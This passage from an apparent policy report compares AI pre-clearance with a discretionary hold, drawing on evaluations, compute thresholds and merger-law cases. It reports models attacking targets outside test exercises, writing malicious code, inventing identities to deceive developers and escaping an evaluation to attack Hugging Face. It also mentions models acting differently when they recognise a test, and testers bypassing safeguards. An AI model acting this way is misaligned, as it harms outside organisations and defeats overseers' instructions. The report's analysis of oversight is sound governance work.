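Compared with the basic hold, pre-clearance stops 0.56 more dangerous models a year, or about one every 21 months, and delays 30.4 more safe ones. That is about 54 more safe models delayed for each extra dangerous one stopped, so pre-clearance does better if the harm avoided by stopping a dangerous model (H) is more than about 54 times the cost of a typical wait (C). If a typical wait cost £5 million, the harm avoided would have to be more than about £270 million.

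Notification greatly narrows the gap. If it raised q to 0.9, officials with a hold would miss only 0.14 more dangerous models a year than under pre-clearance, or about one more every seven years. H would then have to exceed 217 times C. This calculation leaves out any short automatic wait after each notice, which would delay every safe model.

The last row shows what happens if the regulator is overstretched. In the basic case, officials review about nine models a year under a hold and 40 under pre-clearance. If the same testers had to cover all 40, they would probably review each one less well. If s fell below 0.42, officials would miss more dangerous models under pre-clearance than under the hold, and pre-clearance would still delay every safe model.

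### What testers found in GPT-6 Astra

The best recent evidence about s comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI had concluded that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Before the release, AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises inside a simulation to see whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. In the simulation, someone appeared to have left the internet connection on by accident, and earlier attempts at the exercise had failed.

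It did so in 60 of 499 runs, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Among other things, Astra wrote malicious code for an outside software project and invented identities to deceive the project's developers. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more clearly, the number fell to 2 of 500.

AISI published its own account on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people use) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra's 29.2% is well above the rate in the system card, but the two accounts may not count the same runs or behaviour. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so neither rate for Astra describes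 the product that customers received.

Testers can find alarming behaviour before a release, but that does not stop the release. OpenAI launched Astra with its safeguards on. A regulator with a veto would have had to decide whether those safeguards were good enough, and whether an attack on imaginary targets justified a delay. One official might have held the model, while another might have let it through because clearer instructions almost eliminated the problem. So s is the probability that testers find a danger multiplied by the probability that officials act on the finding. If testers find a danger 80% of the time and officials act on 80% of those findings, s is 0.64.

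AISI also knew what to look for, because it designed the exercise around recent cases of models attacking real software projects. It acknowledged that a full assessment would require testers to spot failures that no earlier model had shown, and called this an urgent and open problem. A regulator should therefore expect to catch known dangers more often than new ones. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that they will behave well in use.

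Testers may also have very little time. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and warned that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, partly because the period was so short. Testers may underestimate a model if they limit how much computation it can use. AISI has found that raising the limit changes both the measured ability of AI agents and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve.

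Testers may need time to recognise that a flaw is dangerous. In July 2025 CAISI, the American testing centre, worked on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. It had early access and later attacked the released version too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws and at first thought they were useless to an attacker. After more work, CAISI combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time. A reviewer with a fixed deadline might have dismissed the two flaws as harmless. This is a reason to continue testing after release, which Parliament could require under either design.

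### Dangerous models that developers withhold themselves

OpenAI later shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, without any order from a regulator. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* attributes the decision to the same risk of unauthorised attacks. By mid-November the company had released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI's decision is relevant to p because p should count only the dangerous models that developers still intend to release. Under either design, a regulator adds little if a company reliably stops its own dangerous models, and much more if the company is careless or under heavy commercial pressure. With the other figures unchanged, H must exceed about 283 times C if 1% of a developer's releases are dangerous, but only about 11 times C if 20% are. One voluntary decision by OpenAI is little evidence of where other developers fall in that range,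 or of what OpenAI would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

The value of p also depends on what counts as dangerous. AISI's first trends report, in December 2025, found that testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they examined, but that the time they needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. If every model that skilled attackers can misuse is dangerous, p is close to 1 and a regulator would hold almost everything, whereas p may be far below 5% if only a model that would cause a catastrophe counts. Someone therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable before the regulator can estimate p.

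### Could officials pick out the right models?

AISI has more experience of frontier models than almost any other public body, but it still misjudged how fast they would improve. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. On 1 December AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, on the market since September, had done so in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed.

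This doesn't prove that officials would have failed to call in either model, since any sensible regulator would look at OpenAI's flagship. The concern is greater for releases that look like modest updates. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A developer could honestly describe the newer model as faster and cheaper, and an official might reasonably treat the release as routine, even though speed and price matter a great deal to an attacker with many targets.

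TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of the model, but that its findings became public two weeks after the model was released. Officials would have needed the results before launch to impose a hold in time.

Merger control gives another reason to be wary of discretion. In 2019 Andrea Coscelli, then head of the CMA, said that five technology giants had made more than 400 acquisitions in a decade, and that competition authorities had examined only a handful and blocked none (quoted in Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023, *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*). Nobody knows how many of those deals were harmful, so this very low examination rate cannot give a value for q.

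There is even less evidence about r, but the formula shows why it matters. In the invented case, officials are three times as likely to call in a dangerous model as a safe one, and pre-clearance does better once H exceeds 54 times C. If they chose at random, q and r would be equal, and that threshold would fall to about 27 times C, whatever share of models they called in. If officials called in every flagship regardless of its test results, they might raise q, but they would also raise r and lose much of the hold's advantage.

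The formula also favours pre-clearance by assuming that a review is equally likely to stop any dangerous model. The models that officials fail to call in are the ones that look ordinary, and these might look ordinary to the testers too. If a review would stop only 40% of them instead of 70%, pre-clearance would stop 0.32 more dangerous models a year, not 0.56, and H would have to exceed 95 times C. A strong case for reviewing every model therefore needs tests that can find unsuspected dangers, and AISI says those tests are the hardest to design.

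### How much harm a stop avoids

A model's performance in a test is a poor guide to H. Zero Energy had automatic defences but no security team watching for intruders, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. A faulty router setting also put the models further inside the network than AISI intended. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI stressed that a real attacker would also have to gain initial access and avoid or outpace the people defending the network. H should include both the chance that attackers fail and the possibility that they repeat a $168 attack against thousands of organisations.

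H also depends on whether the regulator can limit the damage later. Ottaviani and Wickelgren analyse a regulator that can either block an activity at the start or let it begin, learn its true effect and then decide whether to reverse it. They find that the regulator should block the activity at the start only if it is harmful on average and reversing it would cost more than a certain amount. If reversal costs little, even an activity that looks harmful on average can be worth trying, because the regulator will soon know more and can still stop it.

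Being able to learn and change course after release helps the regulator with a hosted model but hardly at all with an open-weight one, which it has to judge from what it knows on the day of release.

Their model does not fit AI testing perfectly. In the basic version, the regulator learns nothing until the activity has begun, so it should never block something that looks beneficial on average. Testing can reveal a danger before release, which is a reason to delay even a promising AI model. Ottaviani and Wickelgren also note that a company may deliberately make reversal more expensive, and suggest that Facebook did so by integrating WhatsApp with its own platform. If hospitals had rebuilt their booking systems around Heron within a month of its launch, officials would hesitate to suspend it.

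*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) extends the analysis to a company that pays for tests before launch and a regulator that keeps learning afterwards. The paper compares liability, a power to withdraw products, and prior approval backed by withdrawal. When a good product would benefit society much more than it benefits the company, a strict approval standard discourages the company from doing the research at all. The paper concludes that the regulator should then approve products leniently and withdraw them if enough bad news arrives.

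That supports a short wait and a selective hold for hosted models, but only if withdrawal works. Henry and colleagues contrast drugs, which typically take 12 years to go from laboratory tests to American approval, with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the US aviation regulator authorised after less than two years of tests. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, before regulators around the world grounded the rest. The grounding came far too late, but it worked. A regulator that had approved an open-weight model too leniently could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.

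The threat of withdrawal may also make companies more careful before launch. In the same analysis, a company that fears withdrawal may launch later than one that fears only lawsuits, if further testing is cheap. Many tests of frontier models are cheap compared with a clinical trial, but each week of waiting may be expensive once a rival has launched.

The threat of lawsuits could deter some dangerous releases without giving the government any power to delay them. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations in choosing between rules before harm and liability after it: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the damage, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. Developers usually know most about their own models, which favours liability, but the next two considerations strongly favour prior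 rules. Suppose a model caused £50 billion of damage, its developer had £10 billion, and there was an even chance that victims could trace the attack to the model and sue. The developer would expect to pay £5 billion, a tenth of the harm, so it would take too little care.

A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), shows why prior rules have a drawback. A regulator that can't tell how risky each company is must set one standard for all of them, which suits the average company but is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. Using both systems is generally best, because the regulator can set a lower standard and let the fear of lawsuits make the riskier companies do more. But if companies expect to avoid paying most of the damages, liability adds nothing and safety depends on the rule alone.

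It makes sense to apply the formula separately to hosted and open-weight models, because officials can withdraw only hosted models after release. Suppose a wait cost £5 million and the other figures stayed the same. Since officials could otherwise suspend a dangerous hosted model within days, stopping its release might avoid only £100 million of harm, in which case a hold would do better. Pre-clearance would do better for open-weight models if stopping a dangerous one avoided £1 billion of harm.

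### Harm before any release

Both powers apply to releases, but models can also cause harm while developers are still testing them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken out of one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. Blocking every OpenAI release that summer would not have prevented the attack. Later the same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into three organisations' systems during its own security tests, because someone had left a test environment connected to the internet.

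Developers can make such accidents less likely. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tightened access to Astra's stored parameters, began monitoring all its work with outside tools, and put staff on call to stop it. It also required the model to pass behavioural tests before employees could use it, and at first restricted its internal use. In its later account of Astra's development, OpenAI accepts that a model with such hacking skills needs safeguards during development as well as before deployment.

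A British law could make similar precautions compulsory, but it would need separate rules for training, testing and internal use. The Commons committee's proposed power to interrupt high-risk training runs and tests would cover some of this, and Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait before a developer uses a much more capable model to build the next one would cover another part. Both would be hard to enforce against work in a Californian data centre. A developer that cannot launch a model may also use it more heavily in-house while it waits, so a power over releases alone could slightly increase the risk from internal use.

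The regulator's own tests can cause harm too. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had given the models live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off their cyber filters, according to OpenAI. OpenAI says its model was responsible for two of the 19 actions. AISI said the agents had targeted real people and organisations. It has since changed its security but says work remains. In the invented case, pre-clearance would mean more than four times as many reviews as a hold, and so more chances for a test to go wrong.

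### Models released abroad

In the formula, H is the harm that a hold avoids, which for a British regulator may be a small part of the harm a model could do. If AISI's tests kept Heron off the British market but no other, the hold would protect a British hospital from faults in a Heron system it would otherwise have bought, and might hinder some criminals in the UK. It would do much less against attacks from abroad, as the government argued when it rejected the emergency shutdown power.

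A British hold would achieve more if it led the developer to delay the release everywhere. Even then, other companies would eventually offer something similar, and some would publish their models' parameters. AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI based the estimate on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In a joint assessment around the same time, AISI and CAISI found that a third Chinese model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American models.

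If that gap holds, open-weight models should match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability between January and April 2027. A 90-day worldwide delay at launch would have taken up roughly half of the period in which only closed models had that ability. The delay might have gained more time if open-weight developers learn from closed models, since they would have started later, but it would have gained almost none if another company had been ready to launch an equally capable model. The estimate covers only hacking, so the gap for biological weapons could be longer or shorter.

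This limit affects both designs, but it weakens the case for pre-clearance more. If a British decision prevented only a tenth of the harm that a worldwide one would, the full harm in the invented case would have to exceed about 543 times C, rather than 54, for reviewing every model to be worthwhile. The cost of delay would not shrink in the same way, because British customers would still wait for every safe model while their foreign competitors used it.

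Those customers include people defending computer networks. Hugging Face tried to use American frontier models to analyse the July attack, but their safeguards hindered the work. It used GLM 5.2 instead, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). A regulator might therefore want to let vetted defenders use a strong hacking model while its release is on hold. A few months would be enough for some organisations to disconnect old systems and rehearse their response to an attack, as the National Cyber Security Centre now advises, but they would gain little from the hold if they waited until the launch to start.

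## Which models the rule should cover

Parliament must define which models the rule covers before anyone knows which ones will be dangerous, so the rule may miss some, a possibility the comparison so far has ignored. A poor definition does more damage under pre-clearance than under a hold power, because a dangerous model just below the threshold escapes review and a harmless one just above it has to wait. Officials with a hold power can leave the harmless model alone and, if Parliament has worded the power loosely, call in the dangerous one.

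In the invented case, officials stop 1.40 of the two dangerous releases a year under pre-clearance and 1.26 under a hold with notification. If the threshold misses a quarter of dangerous models, they stop only 1.05 under pre-clearance. With a power to hold models both above and below the threshold, they also stop 1.05 if they call in 90% of the dangerous models above it, where developers must notify them, and 30% of those below. Far fewer safe models have to wait than under pre-clearance.

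A loose test makes the law less predictable. If a hold can apply to any general-purpose model that may pose a serious risk, a start-up can't be sure whether officials will scrutinise its product. That uncertainty is tolerable under a hold, but under pre-clearance a company that misread a vague definition would break the law simply by launching. Developers would therefore need a definition they can check for themselves.

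### Compute, size, capability or release type

Most existing rules start from training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), compute reflects both the size of a model and the amount of data it learned from, and a developer can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission nevertheless calls it an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

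| Regime | Compute line (FLOP) | Other test | Models below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developer can contest its model's classification | Commission can designate them |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 | $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending a year | Agency reviews the criteria at least annually |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | More than $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties | Legislature would have to change the law |
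| US executive order | None | Classified benchmark of hacking ability | Not applicable |

New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. A model trained with 5×10^25 operations would be above the EU's threshold but below both states' thresholds.

The EU's line creates only a presumption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. The Commission can also designate a model below the line if it is as capable as the most advanced ones, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but needs new reasons.

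Both exceptions would be useful in a British law. The right to contest would let the maker of a large video generator argue that its model can't help anyone break into a network, and the power to designate would bring an unusually efficient Heron under the rule. But under pre-clearance, the regulator would have to decide such arguments quickly, or the developer would wait almost as long as it would for clearance.

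Tests based on a company's size are meant to spare smaller developers. Anthropic's proposal would cover a company only if it passed the compute line and also met either the revenue or the spending test. Officials could check both figures in company accounts, and a university that trained one large model would be exempt. However, a developer's small budget does not make its model safer. A start-up that spent $200 million on research and gave away the parameters of Heron Open would escape the rule. A size test is therefore better suited to duties such as regular reporting than to control over irreversible releases.

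Measured capability is closest to what the regulator cares about. The US executive order measures hacking ability with a classified benchmark that several agencies develop, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But she points out that smaller companies and outside researchers can't know where the threshold lies or whether officials apply it consistently.

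The order's framework was still unpublished in mid-October, more than two months after its deadline. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists the models it covers as unresolved. That uncertainty would make compulsory pre-clearance unworkable, because a developer could not tell whether it was allowed to launch.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, proposes a sensible compromise based on export controls. For decades, American officials have published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping their assessment methods secret. They could likewise publish the level of compute or hacking ability that triggers a review, but keep the tests secret.

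Even a public capability threshold is partly circular, because someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires it to be tested. The developer would normally run that first test and could get a low score by giving the model too little time or poor tools. Parliament could address this by requiring developers to run a standard set of tests on any model above a compute threshold, and making the need for clearance depend on the results. The regulator would need a right to repeat the tests.

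Release type is the easiest of the four to observe, and a stricter rule for open-weight models needs no estimate of compute. But release type alone doesn't indicate whether a model is dangerous, so without a second test the rule would cover thousands of small open models, including students' projects.

The word "release" also needs a definition. The European Commission counts a model as on the market when it first becomes available in the EU through a download, a cloud service or another company's product. It also counts internal use that is essential to a service for other people. A British law with a similar definition would cover a bank that never sold its model but used it to decide who got a loan, but not a developer that used a model only for its own research.

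### How many models each line covers

The best public count comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, but its published list stops in mid-2025. Epoch names 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations and mentions 22 more that might have reached that threshold. Of the 25 models with a numerical estimate, only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5×10^26, were above 10^26. Raising the EU's threshold of 10^25 to the American states' 10^26 would therefore have excluded almost all of the models with numerical estimates.

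The list also shows that training compute can be a poor measure of danger. It includes the video generators Sora and Veo 2, and the original GPT-4 from 2023, which is far weaker than current models. It leaves out OpenAI's o4-mini, because Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained it with less than 10^25 FLOP. Yet o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, was much better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming.

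More recent figures are forecasts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one. Its central projection for 2030 is 235. For the EU's lower threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecast between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. The European Commission must publish a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk, which would give a firmer count, but does not appear to have done so yet.

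These numbers would probably understate a regulator's caseload. Epoch AI counts training runs rather than product launches, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear as one model. It also includes only notable models that the public knows about.

The forecasts have already caused an argument in Brussels. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold so that fewer local companies would face the extra duties. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026. But in April it had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold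 within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI*.

The rule could limit the number of models it covers by setting a compute threshold relative to the largest training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. Epoch AI's central projection is that developers would release about 11 models above that threshold in 2030, few enough for testers to examine each one properly. But a model that was still dangerous could fall below the threshold because a rival had used more compute to train another. Developers would also need to know how much compute the largest run used, which companies often keep secret.

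### How a compute line goes out of date

Raising the line would reduce the number of harmless models that have to wait, but would also let more dangerous ones escape. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, through better training methods and cleaner data, or by training a small model on a larger one's answers. If a capability needs C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, after t years it needs:

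C ÷ g^t

Suppose a developer needs 10^26 operations today to produce a model that can attack hospital networks. The requirement would fall to the EU's line of 10^25 in about 25 months if efficiency improved threefold a year, or about 15 months if it improved sixfold. The developer could avoid coverage under California's line of 10^26 almost immediately, because even a small improvement would bring the requirement below it.

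Nobody knows how quickly the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. This means it fell about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Across that range, the capability in the hospital example would take between 17 months and nearly four years to reach the EU's threshold.

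Even that range may be too narrow. The study measured how well models trained between 2012 and 2023 predicted text, and hacking ability may improve at a different pace. It also left out techniques applied after the main training run, which have since produced large gains in reasoning and programming. A sixfold rate is therefore possible, but it is only a guess.

In Epoch AI's central scenario, the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, or about 21-fold in two years. More and more models that are ordinary for their time will pass a fixed compute threshold, while some dangerous ones fall below it. A regulator can't correct both errors by moving the threshold, because reducing one increases the other.

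Anthropic accepts that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall and that a capability threshold may then make sense. It also proposes an annual review, which would help only if the regulator could act on the result. In the sixfold case, a law that took 18 months to amend would change after the compute needed for the capability had dropped below the EU's line. Parliament would do better to let the regulator change the compute line by a quick, published procedure and to use that line mainly to identify models for testing.

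### Fine-tuned versions, tools and small updates

Developers often change their models, so a law needs to say when a changed model counts as a new one. The EU uses different tests for a model's original developer and for other companies that modify it.

Further training by the original developer never creates a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's account of the guidelines. That rule can work in the EU, where duties such as assessing risks continue after launch. Copying it into a British pre-clearance law that applied only to new models would be a serious mistake, because the company behind Heron could clear a modest first version and then train it for two more years without needing another decision.

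Another company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If Heron took 3×10^26 operations to train, a security firm would have to use more than 10^26 operations to modify it before becoming a provider. The European Commission chose a high threshold so that most businesses could adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. A company that exceeds the threshold takes on those duties only for its modification.

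Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* explains that if the firm doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the threshold for the most capable models becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24. This is about a thirtieth of the threshold for a firm that knows Heron's true figure, so a firm could become a provider only because Heron's developer didn't disclose that figure.

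The one-third rule is reasonable for a company that adapts a model to write insurance letters, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a change is. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of its original training compute. The researcher who retrained Heron Open in the earlier example would fall far below the one-third threshold. A better test for a British law would be whether a change had made the model more dangerous, regardless of the compute used. The law could still exempt companies that had no reason to suspect their changes had done so.

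Tools are even harder for a compute rule to cover, because a developer can give a model a web browser, a code editor or a team of other models without training it any further. Letting the model work on a problem for longer doesn't require more training either. Much of the risk from OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for example, came from what it could do with a computer. Parliament could require notice whenever a change materially improves a dangerous ability or weakens a safeguard, much as Anthropic proposes for publishing system cards.

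A developer could get round even that rule with frequent small updates. Suppose it must notify the regulator when an update improves Heron's score on a hacking test by more than 10% over the previous version. Six updates of 8% each would raise the score by 59% without requiring notice. If the law instead compared each update with the last version the regulator had examined, the second update would require notice, since two 8% improvements compound to almost 17%. The developer could still release repairs and cosmetic changes immediately.

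### What companies do below a merger threshold

Merger law offers evidence of how companies respond to a size threshold. In 2001 the United States raised its general threshold for reporting mergers from $15 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compared newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply. Larger deals did not show the same change, so a general rise in mergers is an unlikely explanation.

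American officials could still investigate and challenge the exempt deals, but they rarely did so once companies stopped telling them about mergers. The same could happen with a discretionary hold, so a broad legal power may not make up for a narrow duty to notify. In the earlier formula, q could fall close to zero for models that nobody has to report.

*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) examines whether established drug companies bought possible rivals to shut them down, using data on more than 16,000 drug projects that began at over 4,000 companies. Acquired projects were 23.4% less likely to continue in development when the buyer already had a competing product than when it did not. The paper estimates that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample were made to shut down a possible rival.

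Deals between companies with competing drugs also clustered just below the American reporting threshold, whereas other drug deals did not. This suggests that some buyers arranged their deals to avoid scrutiny, although it can't prove why any one company agreed a particular price. Many drug projects fail anyway, so the estimate of how many buyers acted to suppress competition also depends on whether the other acquisitions are a fair comparison.

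AI developers could respond in a similar way. A company planning a run of 1.1×10^25 operations could stop at 9×10^24 and lose little capability. An outsider would struggle to notice, because Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Companies at the frontier would find it harder to stay under a low threshold, since they would have to give up most of their compute and fall behind their rivals. They could more easily avoid the rule by describing a new model as an update to an old one.

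No comparable study of AI developers seems to exist, so the size of the problem is unknown. Keeping a capability threshold secret would make it harder for developers to aim just below it, which is an advantage of the American benchmark. A British regulator could get some of this benefit by publishing its threshold but varying the test questions. It could also require developers to keep records of the compute they use and provide them on request.

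### Reaching a model below the line

Officials will sometimes discover that a model below the threshold is dangerous. The Illumina-Grail merger case shows what can happen if the law gives officials no clear power to act below a threshold. In 2020 Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, agreed to buy Grail, which was developing a blood test for early signs of cancer. Grail had no sales in Europe, so the deal did not meet the turnover thresholds of the EU or any member state.

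The European Commission still thought the deal might harm competition. It invited national authorities to refer the deal to it under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets member states ask the Commission to examine certain smaller mergers. France made the request and other countries joined it. Illumina completed the purchase during the review. The Commission prohibited the merger in 2022 and fined Illumina €432 million in 2023 for not waiting.

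On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had never had jurisdiction, because the Commission could not encourage or accept a request from a country whose own merger law gave it no power to examine the deal. The Court stressed that companies must be able to work out easily whether they need approval and from whom. If the thresholds missed important deals, the Court said, it was for legislators to change them, and member states could also widen their own powers. The Commission then withdrew its decisions in the case, including the fine.

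The Court objected to officials applying a provision to cases it did not cover. The judgment does not stop legislators from creating a power over smaller deals. Italy already had one, and used it in 2024 to examine Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai before referring the deal to the Commission, which cleared it.

A British court would not have to follow the ruling, which interpreted an EU regulation. But a developer that received an unexpected order would make a similar argument about predictability. Parliament should therefore state that the regulator can designate a model below the threshold, what evidence it needs to do so, and when the designation takes effect. Designation should take effect only when the developer receives written notice, so that an earlier launch does not become unlawful retroactively.

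With such a power, a pre-clearance regime would include a discretionary hold for every model below its threshold. Wollmann's findings suggest that officials would seldom use the hold if they had to discover those models themselves. A second, lower compute threshold could help. A developer whose model reached it would send the regulator a short notice with its test results but would not have to wait to release the model.

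## Legal certainty and the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5

A clear threshold helps a developer planning a launch work out whether the rule applies to its model. The developer also wants to know when a decision will come and what will satisfy the regulator, and the threshold doesn't help with either.

Pre-clearance can settle the first two. The company behind Heron could compare its training compute with the threshold, file its application and count the days to the deadline. But it might still not know what test result it needed for clearance.

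A hold can leave all three open. If an Act said only that a minister may delay a release in the interests of safety, Heron's developer couldn't tell whether the minister would act, how long the delay would last or what fix would end it. Even if the model launched without objection, the developer would have no decision to rely on.

Parliament can remove much of this doubt by limiting the power in the statute. In June 2026 the US government acted against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 under a power with very few such limits.

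### Three days on the market

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for defending computer networks.

Anthropic had told the government the launch date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The US government, AISI and private organisations had also spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic test Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), nobody found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

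On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave officials a report. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies contacted the administration that night or the next morning.

A company source said that at 1pm on Friday the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. Anthropic kept them running. At 5:21pm it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees in the United States. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), the requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties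 but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

Americans could still lawfully use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Fable 5's users had lost access by about 10pm.

### The government's account and Anthropic's

Officials say they had a credible warning and that Anthropic would not cooperate. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past Fable's safeguards. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order when Amodei refused, as Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. A White House official said the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings, according to *Inside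 What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Officials had also told Anthropic that this launch would be the first test of the new executive order on voluntary testing, according to sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the decision before a congressional committee in July. He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call, and that CAISI is the part of the department that makes such assessments. He also said that a letter of this kind, unlike a licence application, did not need review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026).

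The government may also have acted because officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the technique, according to a Semafor report that Nolan cites. Nobody has confirmed this publicly, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it.

Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that other public models could do the same, and that a general standard of withdrawing models over such findings would halt almost every new frontier release. It later reported that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report.

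Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing the problem down. *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (Fudan University, 2026) notes that the order threatened the company's reputation for safety shortly before a possible stock market listing. But some outsiders agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom it had shown the Amazon report, told Axios that the response seemed out of proportion. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals.

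Most of the public evidence about how serious the flaw was comes from Anthropic and people who share its view, because the government has published almost none. The government could still have been right, especially if it held secret intelligence.

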